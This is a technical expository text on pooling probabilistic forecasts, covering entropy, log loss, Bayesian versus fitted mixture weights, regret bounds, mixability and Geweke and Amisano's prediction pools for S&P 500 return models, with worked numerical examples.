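When the real chance of a flood is 0.6, A alone has an expected loss of 0.984 nats and B alone 1.055. With weight 4/7 on A, the mixture forecasts 0.6 and its expected loss is 0.673, which is the entropy of the flood outcome, so no forecaster could do better. When the real chance is 0.95, the best mixture puts all its weight on A and forecasts 0.9. Its expected loss is 0.017 nats higher than that of a 0.95 forecast. No choice of weights can remove this gap, because an average of 0.9 and 0.2 is never above 0.9.

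Small differences in log loss can matter in practice. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) interprets the log score through betting, where the shortfall from the best forecast is lost growth in wealth. Suppose a bettor divides all their money between "flood" and "no flood" in proportion to their forecast, and a winning stake pays back double. The natural logarithm of their wealth then grows by an average of 0.693 minus their expected log loss per bet. If the real chance of a flood is 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 gives growth of 0.020 per bet and a forecast of 0.55 gives 0.015, so a difference of 0.005 nats in log loss reduces the bettor's growth by a quarter.

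Because −ln x is convex, the mixture's loss on any outcome is at most the weighted average of the models' losses, whatever the real chance of a flood. If the river floods, A's loss is 0.105 and B's is 1.609, an average of 0.857, while the equal mixture's loss is 0.598. If it does not flood, the average is 1.263 and the mixture's loss is 0.799. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses this argument to justify averaging the probabilities from five runs of a forecasting system on each question. The best model can still have a lower loss than the mixture, as A does here if there is a flood.

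Under the Brier score, the mixture's loss is lower than its members' average loss by the same amount for every outcome. In the river example this advantage is 0.245, which equals the disagreement term. Krüger proves that the advantage is constant for a family of rules that includes the Brier score, and notes a tension in that more disagreement raises the mixture's entropy, and so the loss expected under its own forecast, but also increases its advantage. Log loss is not in that family. Its advantage is 0.260 nats after a flood and 0.464 nats after a spring without one, while the disagreement is 0.275 nats.

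### Disagreement as a sign of ignorance

Machine-learning researchers often train several neural networks for the same task and average their predictions. They treat the average entropy as uncertainty in the event itself, called aleatoric, and the disagreement as uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge, called epistemic. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard for several tasks, including choosing which data to label next and detecting inputs unlike the training data.

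This interpretation is valid only if the spread of the models matches reality. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives a sufficient condition. For the river, the condition would mean that among cases where the mixture puts half its weight on 0.9 and half on 0.2, the real chance is 0.9 in half of them and 0.2 in the rest. The arithmetic of the split does not ensure this. If both models gave 0.9 and the real chance was 0.5, their disagreement would be zero and the entropy of their average 0.325, but the expected loss would be 1.204.

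Mutual information has also drawn objections as a measure of ignorance, some of which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarises. One is that it is not highest under complete ignorance. Suppose a mixture spreads its weight evenly over every probability from 0 to 1, which is one way to represent knowing nothing. Its mutual information is 0.193 nats, compared with 0.693 for two equally weighted models that are certain of opposite answers.

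*Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested disagreement as a way to choose which 10 per cent of a system's cases to send for review. In all 40 test settings, disagreement caught a smaller share of the system's errors than the entropy of the average did, by 13 to 65 percentage points. The river example suggests one reason. If every model gives 0.5, the models do not disagree, but a yes/no answer based on their average will be wrong half the time. The entropy of the average is the better guide to likely errors, though it is not a reliable estimate of the loss.

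### Why minimising the mixture's entropy fails

The weights that minimise the entropy of the average are not necessarily the best weights, even though a good mixture has a low expected log loss and, in the simulation, that loss equals the entropy of the average.

The error is that the weights in the simulation set both the forecast and how often each model generates the outcome. Changing them to reduce the entropy therefore changes the simulated river as well as the forecast, while the real river stays the same. Entropy is lowest for the simulated river that is easiest to predict.

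Disagreement is never negative, so the entropy of the average is never below the weighted average of the models' entropies. This makes it concave in the weights. It also means that the entropy of the average is never below the lowest entropy of any single model, so its minimum is at one of the ends, where one model has all the weight. As the weight on A rises from 0 to 1, the entropy of the average starts at 0.500, climbs to 0.693 when the forecast is 0.5, and then falls to its minimum of 0.325, so the procedure gives A all the weight.

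Minimising entropy therefore always selects a single model, the most confident one, without using any data. Suppose the real chance of a flood is 0.2, exactly as B predicts. The procedure still puts all the weight on A, whose entropy is only 0.325, but the analyst's expected loss is 1.863. The expected loss would have been 0.500 with B alone and 0.758 with equal weights.

Summing the entropy of the average over a hundred rivers still puts the minimum at a single model, because a sum of concave functions is concave. If the two models gave 0.9 and 0.1, they would be equally confident and would tie, but either one would still have lower entropy than any mixture of them.

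Some training methods favour confident models by design. *Weighted Ensemble Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a way to train networks without labels in which each ensemble member's weight falls exponentially as the entropy of its predictions rises. A setting controls how steeply the weight falls. At a setting of 1, A would get a weight of 0.544, and steeper settings would bring its weight closer to 1. The method uses these weights to decide how much each member contributes to training. Using them to combine forecasts would have the same flaw as minimising entropy, because the formula does not use outcomes.

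Forecast weights have to be fitted to observed outcomes, and the fitting does not use the mixture's entropy. Suppose the analyst has records of twenty springs in which A gave a flood probability of 0.9, B gave 0.2, and the river flooded in twelve. The average log loss of a mixture over those springs is the cross-entropy between the observed flood frequency, 0.6, and the mixture's forecast. It is lowest when the forecast is also 0.6, which requires a weight of 4/7 on A.

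### Maximum entropy and the worst case

Maximising entropy does have a justification when there are no outcomes to learn from. Under the principle of maximum entropy, associated with the physicist E. T. Jaynes, a forecaster chooses the highest-entropy distribution consistent with what they know. Statisticians and philosophers have long argued about why anyone should follow this principle. Grünwald and Dawid emphasise one reason, that the chosen distribution is also the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected log loss. They trace this reason back at least to work by Flemming Topsøe in 1979.

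Suppose the analyst knows only that the real chance of a flood is between 0.2 and 0.9. The entropy is highest at 0.5, which the mixture gives with a weight of 3/7 on A. A forecast of 0.5 loses 0.693 whatever the real chance is. Any other forecast has a worse worst case, because its expected loss is more than 0.693 if the real chance is 0.5. If the analyst learned that the chance was at least 0.6, the highest entropy would be at 0.6. The expected loss from forecasting 0.6 would then be 0.673 if the real chance was 0.6, and less if it was higher.

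The principle is most often applied when the forecaster knows an average. For example, suppose a machine breaks down zero, one or two times a week, with a known average of 4/7 breakdowns a week. Of the distributions with this average, the one with the highest entropy gives the three counts probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Each extra breakdown halves the probability and so adds 0.693 to the loss. The loss for k breakdowns is 0.560 + 0.693k, so the expected loss is 0.560 + 0.693 × 4/7 = 0.956 under any distribution with that average.

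Any distribution with this average has a cross-entropy of 0.956 with the forecast, which is also the forecast's own entropy. A distribution's entropy can't exceed its cross-entropy with the forecast, so none of these distributions has a higher entropy than the forecast. If the machine really follows 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, any other forecast has an expected loss above 0.956, and so a worse worst case. For example, a forecast of 3/7, 4/7 and 0 also has the right average, but its expected loss is infinite if two breakdowns are possible.

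Grünwald and Dawid extend the result to other scoring rules, each with its own entropy. Under the Brier score, the forecast for the machine with the smallest worst-case expected loss is 0.548, 0.333 and 0.119. The general theorem requires the set of possible distributions to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. If the real chance of a flood could only be 0.9 or 0.2, B's 0.2 would have the higher entropy, but forecasting it would give an expected loss of 1.471 if A were right. The best forecast is still 0.5, because expected loss is linear in the real chance, so the worst case over the two candidates is the same as over everything between them.

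Grünwald and Dawid take no position for or against maximum entropy, but they warn that worst-case reasoning has problems of its own and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating. In the river example, the maximum entropy forecast is 0.5 whenever the two models are on opposite sides of 0.5, whether B gives a flood a probability of 0.2 or 0.01. If A is right, this forecast has an expected log loss of 0.693, compared with 0.325 for A's forecast.

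### Weights that minimise the worst extra loss

A forecaster may care more about the loss they could have avoided. If A is right, 0.325 nats of the loss are unavoidable, and if B is right, 0.500 nats are. The rest is the extra loss, which equals the divergence of the correct model from the forecast.

Haussler (1996), in *A General Minimax Result for Relative Entropy*, treats the problem as a game between a statistician and an opponent called Nature. Nature sets odds on the models and draws one at random, and the statistician makes a forecast without knowing which was drawn. The statistician's loss is the divergence of the drawn model from the forecast. If the statistician knows the odds, the best forecast is the average of the models' predictions, weighted by those odds, and the expected loss is the disagreement term. Nature therefore does best by choosing the odds that maximize the disagreement.

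Haussler proved that the smallest worst-case extra loss a single forecast can guarantee without knowing the odds equals the largest disagreement that any weights can produce. The forecast that achieves this guarantee is a mixture of the models or a limit of such mixtures. Information theorists call this result the redundancy-capacity theorem. Robert Gallager and Boris Ryabko proved earlier versions in the 1970s, and Haussler extended it to very general kinds of outcome. The "capacity" is that of a communication channel in which the sender chooses a model and the receiver sees only the outcome. The maximum disagreement is the most information that the channel can carry.

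For the river, the best weights follow from how the disagreement changes as A's weight increases. The rate of change is

KL(0.9, m) − KL(0.2, m).

At equal weights this is 0.293 − 0.258 = 0.035, so giving A a little more weight increases the disagreement. The maximum is where the two divergences are equal, which requires

0.7 ln(m/(1 − m)) = H(0.2) − H(0.9) = 0.175.

This gives a forecast of 0.562, a weight of 0.518 on A, and an extra loss of 0.276 nats whichever model is right. A higher forecast would increase the extra loss if B were right, and a lower one would increase it if A were right, so 0.562 minimizes the worst-case extra loss.

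| Weight on A | Forecast | Loss if A is right | Loss if B is right | Extra loss if A is right | Extra loss if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/7 (highest entropy of the average) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.193 |
| 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.618 | 0.758 | 0.293 | 0.258 |
| 0.518 (highest disagreement) | 0.562 | 0.601 | 0.776 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| 1 (lowest entropy of the average) | 0.9 | 0.325 | 1.863 | 0 | 1.363 |

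Maximising the entropy of the average here makes the total loss the same whichever model is right, while maximising the disagreement makes the extra loss the same. The results differ because the disagreement subtracts the models' own entropies. The two methods give similar weights in this example, but this isn't always so. If B gave a flood 0.6 instead of 0.2, maximising entropy would put all the weight on B, because 0.6 is the least certain forecast available, and the extra loss would be 0.226 if A were right. Maximising the disagreement would give A a weight of 0.538 and limit the extra loss to 0.064 whichever model were right.

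These weights do not measure how credible a model is. Suppose a third model, C, gives a flood a probability of 0.6. The weights that maximise the disagreement are still 0.518 on A, 0.482 on B and 0 on C. C gets no weight because the forecast of 0.562 is already close to it, and the extra loss if C is right is only 0.003. Grünwald and Dawid show that only the models with the largest divergence from the final forecast receive weight. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) describes the guaranteed loss as the "radius" of a family of distributions, with the forecast at the centre and the weighted models on the edge.

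The theorem also covers a series of outcomes, since a model's probabilities for a whole series are also a distribution. The forecaster can then learn from early outcomes when predicting later ones, and the extra loss grows slowly. *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* (2026) cites a 1990 result by Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron that, for regular families of models with d adjustable parameters, the total extra loss over T outcomes is about (d/2) ln T plus a bounded amount. For a coin of unknown bias, d is 1, so the growing part is 2.3 nats after 100 tosses and 3.5 after 1,000.

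The guarantee of 0.276 nats for the river also holds if the real chance of a flood lies anywhere between the two models' forecasts, because the divergence from a fixed forecast is convex in the real chance and is therefore largest at an end of the range. The guarantee can fail outside that range. If the real chance were 0.95, the forecast of 0.562 would have an expected loss 0.390 nats above the entropy of the floods.

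## Ten outcomes: weights that follow from accumulated log loss

The worst-case weights for the river used no outcomes. Once outcomes arrive, an analyst can base each model's weight on its record. Suppose models A and B forecast the same event on ten trials. A gives it a probability of 0.9 every time and B gives it 0.2, and the event happens seven times. A's total log loss is

−7 ln 0.9 − 3 ln 0.1 = 7.645 nats,

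and B's is 11.935.

### Bayes' rule as a rule for weights

Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to one. A model's probability for an outcome is the exponential of minus its log loss, and exponentials multiply when losses add. After any number of trials, therefore,

weight of model k ∝ starting weight of k × exp(−total log loss of k).

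B's total loss is 4.290 nats higher than A's, so if the two models start with equal weights, A ends with e^4.290 = 73 times B's weight. A's share of the total weight is then 0.986.

The analyst can forecast each trial using the weights from the trials before it. The table shows one possible order of outcomes, in which the event does not occur on the third, sixth and ninth trials.

| Trial | Did the event happen? | Weight on A beforehand | Forecast of the mixture | Log loss of the mixture |
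|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.598 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.818 | 0.773 | 0.258 |
| 3 | No | 0.953 | 0.867 | 2.018 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.717 | 0.702 | 0.354 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.919 | 0.844 | 0.170 |
| 6 | No | 0.981 | 0.887 | 2.177 |
| 7 | Yes | 0.865 | 0.805 | 0.216 |
| 8 | Yes | 0.966 | 0.877 | 0.132 |
| 9 | No | 0.992 | 0.895 | 2.250 |
| 10 | Yes | 0.942 | 0.859 | 0.152 |

The losses sum to 8.325 nats. A different order would change the individual losses but not the total or the final weights.

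The same weights also minimise the weighted average of the models' losses plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new weights from the old ones. *Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality* (Reid, Williamson and colleagues, 2014) uses this minimisation problem to generalise Bayes' rule. For the ten trials together, the weighted average loss at the final weights is 7.703 and the divergence from equal weights is 0.622. Their sum, 8.325, is the total loss of the mixture.

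### The ln N guarantee

The Bayesian mixture's accumulated log loss was 0.680 nats higher than that of A, the better model. With two models and equal starting weights, this gap cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, whatever the outcomes.

To prove this, let Sₜ be the sum over the models of starting weight × exp(−total loss after t trials). Before the first trial every loss is zero, so S₀ = 1. The mixture's probability for the outcome of trial t is Sₜ/Sₜ₋₁, because each weight before the trial is one term of Sₜ₋₁ divided by the whole, and multiplying it by the model's probability for the outcome gives the matching term of Sₜ. When these ratios are multiplied over T trials, everything cancels except S_T. If model k has starting weight wₖ and total loss Lₖ, the mixture's total loss is therefore

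L = −ln Σ wₖ exp(−Lₖ).

The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so

L ≤ Lₖ + ln(1/wₖ) for every model k.

With N models and equal starting weights, the last term is ln N. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if an opponent chooses them to hurt the forecaster. It also holds if the models change their forecasts from trial to trial.

The mixture's accumulated log loss minus any model's is exactly the logarithm of the ratio of that model's final weight to its starting weight. For A this is ln(0.986/0.5) = 0.680. Since a final weight can't be more than one, the difference is at most ln(1/wₖ), which is the bound again. Reid and colleagues interpret the bound as the penalty for the starting guess, since ln(1/wₖ) is the divergence between the starting weights and weights that put everything on model k.

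The limit on the mixture's extra log loss, compared with the best model, does not grow with the number of trials and grows slowly with the number of models. With a thousand models given equal starting weights, it is 6.908 nats. No method can guarantee a limit below ln 2 with two models. If one model is certain that the event will happen and the other is certain that it won't, one of them will lose nothing on the first trial. A forecaster who gives the event a probability of 0.5 will lose 0.693 nats, and could lose more with any other forecast.

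The guarantee is relative to the models on the list, which may all be poor. A forecaster who gave probability 0.5 on all ten trials would have lost 6.931 nats, less than A, B or the Bayesian mixture.

The bound also has a betting interpretation. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) shows that a gambler who reinvests their winnings grows their capital fastest in the long run by betting a fraction of it on each outcome equal to that outcome's probability, whatever the posted odds, provided the bookmaker takes no cut. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies a market in which everyone bets this way. The market price is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by wealth. If bettors A and B start with half the money each, the first price is 0.55, and after the event happens A's share is 0.5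 × 0.9/0.55 = 0.818, which is also A's Bayesian weight. After ten trials the market's total loss is 8.325 and A's is 7.645, so A's share is 0.5 × exp(8.325 − 7.645) = 0.986. A's share cannot exceed 1, so the market's total loss can never exceed A's by more than 0.693.

Log loss can also be read as the length of a message. A sender who gives an outcome probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits with arithmetic coding, which spreads the rounding over the whole message. The ten outcomes take 11.03 bits with A's probabilities and 17.22 with B's. A sender who waited for all ten outcomes could use one bit to name the better model and then encode the outcomes with its probabilities, for a total of 12.03 bits. The Bayesian mixture takes 12.01 bits, and the sender doesn't have to name a model. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, for any finite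 set of models, both codes exceed the length of the best model's code by no more than a constant, however long the message is.

### The best fixed mixture in hindsight

If the analyst had instead kept the same weights for all ten trials, the best mixture would have forecast the observed frequency, 0.7, as with the twenty springs of river records. This requires a weight of 5/7 on A and gives a total loss of 6.109 nats, which is 1.537 less than A alone and 2.216 less than the Bayesian mixture. Fixed equal weights would also have beaten both, with a loss of 6.580 nats.

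The Bayesian weights do not approach 5/7, because they depend on the average of the models' losses, while the best fixed mixture depends on the loss of their average forecast. An average of losses is always lowest with all the weight on the model with the smallest total. Moving the weight there can increase the divergence from the starting weights, but that divergence is never more than ln N, while the gap between the models' losses usually keeps growing. The loss of the average forecast curves upwards as the weights change, so it can be lowest when both models have weight.

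With 700 events in 1,000 trials, A's total loss would be 429 nats lower than B's, so B's Bayesian weight would be practically zero. The best fixed mixture would still put a weight of 5/7 on A, and its total loss would be 154 nats lower than the Bayesian mixture's. Models of US stock returns show a similar difference between Bayesian weights and the best fixed weights.

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, describes Bayesian averaging as "soft model selection". The analyst assumes that exactly one model generated all the data and spreads the weight only because they can't yet tell which. In Minka's example, points on a plane belong to a class if they lie inside at least two of three circles. Each model uses one circle and assigns a point to the class if it is inside that circle. An equal vote of the three models is always right, but the Bayesian weights move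 to the circle that fits slightly better than the others, so accuracy falls as the data accumulate. Minka adds that if two models had error rates of 20 and 19.99 per cent, the second would eventually get all the weight.

If one of the models is true, moving all the weight to it is correct. Suppose the real chance of the event is 0.9, as A predicts. A fixed mixture with weight 5/7 on A then loses on average 0.116 nats more than A per trial, or 116 nats over 1,000 trials, while the Bayesian mixture never loses more than 0.693 nats more than A in total. Seven events in ten trials would not be very surprising if A is true, since the probability of exactly seven is 0.057. Eight events or fewer would occur in 26 per cent of ten-trial series, and the best fixed mixture in hindsight would then give some weight to B by chance. Over a longer series the frequency would settle near 0.9 and the weight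 on B would shrink towards zero.

### Learning the weights of a mixture

The analyst knows the best fixed mixture only after seeing the outcomes, but can learn its weights as the outcomes arrive. Minka suggests applying Bayes' rule to the mixtures themselves. For example, the analyst could treat eleven mixtures as models, with weights on A of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and give them equal starting weights. Over the ten trials, the Bayesian average of these mixtures would lose 6.926 nats, 1.399 less than the Bayesian average of A and B alone. Its forecast for the next trial would be 0.666, compared with 0.891 for the average of A and B.

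The longer list gives a higher loss when A is right. If the event had happened all ten times, the loss would have been 1.054 nats for A, 1.747 for the average of A and B, and 2.902 for the average of the eleven mixtures.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1, and set the real chance of the event at 0.5. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the event's observed frequency because money moved to bettors whose beliefs were near that frequency. After 15 rounds, the event had occurred ten times, and the bettors who believed its chance was about 2/3 were the richest.

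Applying Bayes' rule to every possible mixture limits the extra loss to an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of trials, but the computation becomes hard with many models. Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019), in *Soft-Bayes*, analyse a method that needs less computation and moves the weights only part of the way to their Bayesian values after each outcome. If this fraction, the learning rate, is 0.2, A's weight after the first event rises from 0.5 to 0.564 instead of 0.818. At this rate, a model that gave the outcome a probability of zero would lose a fifth of its weight, instead of all of it as under Bayes' rule.

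With a suitable learning rate, the total loss provably exceeds that of the best fixed mixture by at most 2√(TN ln N) + ln N, where T is the number of trials and N is the number of models. With two models, this bound is 8.1 nats for ten trials, too loose to be useful, but for 10,000 trials it is 236 nats, or 0.024 per trial. If the event happened in 70 per cent of those 10,000 trials, the ordinary Bayesian mixture would lose 1,537 nats more than the best fixed mixture. The learning rate behind the 10,000-trial bound is about 0.006, so the weights move very slowly.

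The market of Beygelzimer and colleagues follows the same update if every bettor stakes a fixed fraction of what Kelly's rule recommends. In their simulation with a fraction of 0.2, the price stayed volatile because recent outcomes influenced it more than old ones. A high learning rate therefore prevents the weights from settling, though this may be useful if the best mixture changes. Forecasters can also learn weights for geometric averages from past losses, but the guarantees differ.

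### Mixability and the aggregating algorithm

Bayes' rule is a special case of the aggregating algorithm, which Vovk proposed in 1990 for loss functions in general. The algorithm gives each model a weight proportional to its starting weight × exp(−η × total loss), where η is a positive constant. It then looks for a forecast whose loss, for every possible outcome x, is at most

−(1/η) ln Σ wₖ exp(−η × loss of model k if x occurs),

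where the wₖ are now the current weights.

A loss function is η-mixable if such a forecast exists for any weights and any forecasts by the models, and mixable if this holds for some positive η. By the same argument as for log loss, the algorithm's total loss then exceeds the best model's by at most (ln N)/η. *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice* (Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues, 2010) gives the full proof.

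For log loss with η = 1, exp(−loss) is the probability the model gave to the outcome, so the formula becomes the log loss of the models' arithmetic average. The average therefore meets the condition exactly, and the algorithm reduces to Bayes' rule.

Other mixable losses leave more choice of forecast. Suppose the analyst scores A and B with the Brier score, again with η = 1 and equal weights. The forecast must have a Brier score of at most 0.463 if the event happens and 0.579 if it does not. Any forecast between 0.519 and 0.538 meets both limits, but the ordinary average of 0.55 scores 0.605 if the event does not happen, which is over the limit. Mhammedi and Williamson (2018) note in *Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent* that log loss is exceptional in leaving only one choice of forecast.

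| Loss function | Largest η | Most the algorithm can lose beyond the best of N models |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1 | ln N |
| Brier score, squared errors summed over the answers | 1 | ln N |
| Squared error on a yes/no question, counted once | 2 | 0.5 ln N |
| Spherical score on a yes/no question | 1.414 | 0.707 ln N |
| Absolute error | None | No constant bound |

The spherical score divides the probability of the actual answer by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, then subtracts the result from one. Vovk derives the curvature formula that gives its constant. *Mixability is Bayes Risk Curvature Relative to Log Loss* (van Erven, Reid and Williamson, 2012) also lists relative entropy, the loss for outcomes that are themselves probabilities, as mixable with η = 1. The constants are not directly comparable, because nats and points of Brier score are different units.

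Absolute error on a yes/no question is one minus the probability given to the actual answer, so it is the linear rule with the sign reversed. It is not mixable. If two equally weighted models forecast 1 and 0, the algorithm with η = 1 needs a forecast that loses at most 0.380 whichever answer is right. But the two possible losses of any forecast sum to one, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Lowering η raises the limit, but never to 0.5. Chernov and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for this loss. With η = 1, the algorithm's total loss is at most 1.316 times the best model's plus 1.316 ln N, so the possible excess grows with the best model's loss.

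For proper rules on yes/no questions, van Erven and colleagues show that the largest η is the smallest ratio, over all probabilities p, of the curvature of Shannon entropy to the curvature of the rule's own entropy. Shannon entropy has curvature 1/(p(1 − p)), which is never below 4, and the Brier entropy has curvature 4 everywhere, so the largest η for the Brier score is 1. The rule with entropy 2√(p(1 − p)) is strictly proper but not mixable, because its ratio is also 2√(p(1 − p)), which falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Its loss is √((1 − r)/r) when the actual answer got probability r, and this grows much faster than log loss as r shrinks.

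Shannon entropy also has a special role in updating the weights. Reid and colleagues asked whether the analyst could replace the Kullback-Leibler divergence between old and new weights with a divergence based on another entropy. Mhammedi and Williamson proved that, under regularity conditions, this replacement makes no additional losses mixable, and that the Shannon version has the lowest worst-case bound.

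Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, proved that no method can guarantee a bound below ln N for the Brier score. They also tested the algorithm on bookmakers' odds converted into probabilities. The bound was 2.079 points of Brier score for 6,473 English football matches over three seasons with eight bookmakers, and 1.386 for 10,087 tennis matches with four. In both tests the algorithm's total stayed close to that of the best bookmaker so far, even though some bookmakers forecast poorly and the best one kept changing in football. The bound was fairly tight for tennis and looser for football.

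## Six models of US stock returns: weights fitted to the log score

Bayesian weights end up almost entirely on one model, even when a fixed mixture would have a lower loss. Geweke and Amisano measured this effect in *Optimal Prediction Pools* (working paper 2009, journal article 2011), using six models of daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. They found the mixture weights with the highest total log score, meaning the lowest total log loss.

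### The models and their records

A day's return is 100 times the change in the logarithm of the index. Geweke and Amisano fitted each model to the previous 1,250 trading days, about five years, and scored its probability density for the next day. The forecasts covered 7,324 trading days, from 15 December 1976 to 16 December 2005.

Stock returns have calm and volatile periods, and extreme daily returns are more common than under a normal distribution. The models differ mainly in how they handle these two facts.

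| Model | Forecast of the next return | Total log loss | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-GARCH | Like GARCH below, but with a Student t distribution, which makes extreme days more likely | 9,317.50 | 0 |
| HMNM | The market moves between hidden states, and mixtures of normal distributions describe the returns | 9,336.60 | 19.10 |
| SV | The spread follows a random path of its own, which the model infers from past returns | 9,460.93 | 143.43 |
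| EGARCH | Normal, with a spread that can react differently to rises and falls | 9,549.41 | 231.91 |
| GARCH | Normal, with a spread that depends on the latest surprise and the previous spread | 9,574.41 | 256.91 |
| Gaussian | Normal, with the same spread every day | 10,570.80 | 1,253.30 |

HMNM's log score is only 0.0026 nats per day below t-GARCH's. But Bayesian weights depend on the total difference of 19.10 nats, which would give t-GARCH about 200 million times HMNM's weight if the two started with equal weights. The other four models would have practically no weight.

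### Fitting the weights

Hall and Mitchell (2007), in *Combining density forecasts*, had already proposed fitting mixture weights to the log score. In their earlier paper, *"Optimal" combination of density forecasts* (2004), they instead chose the weights that minimized a goodness-of-fit test statistic. They applied this method to 42 quarterly forecasts of UK inflation from the Bank of England and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, together with a simple benchmark based on past inflation. The best weights were 0.27 on the Bank, 0.73 on the benchmark and zero on the Institute, although the Bank's forecasts did better in the test than the benchmark's.

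Many goodness-of-fit tests exist, and Hall and Mitchell noted that there was no consensus on which to use. Fitting to the log score has a clearer justification. Over a long series, a mixture's average log loss approaches its cross-entropy with the true process, which is the entropy of that process plus the mixture's divergence from it. The weights affect only the divergence, so in the long run the weights with the lowest average loss bring the mixture closest to the truth. The analyst doesn't need to know the truth or include a true model in the mixture.

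The computation is also easy. Suppose that on day t model A gave the actual return a density of aₜ and model B gave it bₜ. With weight w on A, the mixture's total log loss is

L(w) = −Σ ln(w aₜ + (1 − w) bₜ).

Its slope is −Σ (aₜ − bₜ)/mₜ, where mₜ is the mixture's density on day t, and its curvature is

Σ ((aₜ − bₜ)/mₜ)².

A sum of squares is never negative, so the loss is convex in the weights and the log score is concave. Every local minimum of the loss is therefore a global minimum, and a search that always goes downhill will reach the best weights. This holds for any number of models. Once Geweke and Amisano had the six models' densities, they found the best weights in 0.22 seconds.

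The slope also shows which models should get weight. Suppose the analyst takes a tiny share ε of the weight from the whole mixture and gives it to a model with densities pₜ. The total loss changes by about

−ε Σ (pₜ/mₜ − 1),

so the change helps if the ratio of the model's density to the mixture's averages more than one. At the best weights, this average is exactly one for every model in the mixture and at most one for every model left out.

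A model can pass this test even if its own log score is poor. Suppose it gives the actual return half the density that its rival does on nine days out of ten, and ten times the density on the tenth. Its log loss is 0.394 nats per day higher, so its Bayesian weight would soon be negligible. But the ratio of its density to the rival's averages 1.45, so it should get some weight in the mixture. The best weight is 0.1, which makes the mixture's loss 0.018 nats per day lower than the rival's.

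If one of the models is true, the others add nothing in the long run. The expected ratio of any other model's density p to the true density q is Σ q × (p/q) = Σ p = 1, so the true model has the lowest possible loss and gets all the weight. Fitted weights and Bayesian weights then agree. If several models keep substantial weight over a long series, that is evidence that none of them is true.

### Pairs of models

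Geweke and Amisano computed the best weights for all fifteen pairs. These seven show how much the results vary:

| Pair | Best weights | Total log loss | Improvement on the better member |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGARCH and HMNM | 0.471 and 0.529 | 9,280.34 | 56.26 |
| t-GARCH and HMNM | 0.711 and 0.289 | 9,284.72 | 32.78 |
| EGARCH and t-GARCH | 0.323 and 0.677 | 9,296.08 | 21.42 |
| GARCH and HMNM | 0.372 and 0.628 | 9,310.59 | 26.01 |
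| GARCH and t-GARCH | 0.056 and 0.944 | 9,317.12 | 0.38 |
| SV and t-GARCH | 0 and 1 | 9,317.50 | 0 |
| Gaussian and GARCH | 0.043 and 0.957 | 9,539.72 | 34.69 |

The best pair of models, EGARCH and HMNM, excludes the best single model, t-GARCH. The pair's total loss is 37 nats lower than t-GARCH's, though EGARCH alone is 232 nats worse than t-GARCH.

The Gaussian model's log score is 996 nats worse than GARCH's, yet mixing a little of it into GARCH improves the score by 35 nats. A likely reason is that GARCH narrows its forecast in calm periods and then scores badly on a sudden large move, which the Gaussian model's constant spread covers better. The Gaussian model gets no weight when mixed with t-GARCH, which already allows for such moves.

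The working paper's tables give the log score of t-GARCH alone as −9317.50, but its text gives −9315.50 in one place. The figure in the text would make t-GARCH score higher than its best mixture with GARCH, which is impossible because the mixture can put all its weight on t-GARCH. The figure in the tables is consistent with t-GARCH's lead of 19 nats over HMNM.

*Prediction with Misspecified Models* (Geweke and Amisano, 2012) gives an example of how a weak model can help. Model A predicts well most of the time, but assigns a probability below 0.001 to a range of outcomes that occurs about 5 per cent of the time. Model B covers this range, but also assigns a probability of 0.25 to outcomes that almost never happen. Over 100 observations, the expected loss is 269.1 nats for A and 307.5 for B, so B's Bayesian weight is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The best mixture gives B a weight of 0.092 and has an expected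 loss of 230.3, close to the 225.3 of the true distribution.

### The pool of six

When Geweke and Amisano fitted weights to all six models at once, three got positive weight and three got zero. The mixture's total loss was 9,264.83 nats, 52.67 less than t-GARCH alone. On average, the mixture gave each day's actual return a density about 0.7 per cent higher than t-GARCH did. They then removed each of the three positively weighted models in turn and refitted the weights of the rest.

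| Model | Weight in the pool | Rise in the pool's loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| t-GARCH | 0.417 | 15.51 |
| EGARCH | 0.319 | 19.47 |
| HMNM | 0.264 | 31.25 |

The ranking by weight is the reverse of the ranking by contribution. A model's contribution depends on how well the others can replace it. Removing t-GARCH leaves a mixture of EGARCH and HMNM, the best pair, while removing HMNM leaves EGARCH and t-GARCH, a weaker pair.

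The weights do not follow the models' individual log scores either. On its own, SV scores 88 nats better than EGARCH, but it gets no weight. GARCH also gets no weight, but if EGARCH is removed, GARCH gets a weight of 0.060.

These weights were fitted to all 7,324 returns, so no investor could have known them in advance. Geweke and Amisano therefore repeated the exercise, fitting the weights each day only to earlier returns. The pool's loss rose by only 3 nats, to 9,267.82, though the weights moved considerably. For the pair of GARCH and EGARCH, the best weight on EGARCH was 0.628 in hindsight but averaged 0.386 in real time. Using the real-time weights raised that pair's loss by only about 2 nats.

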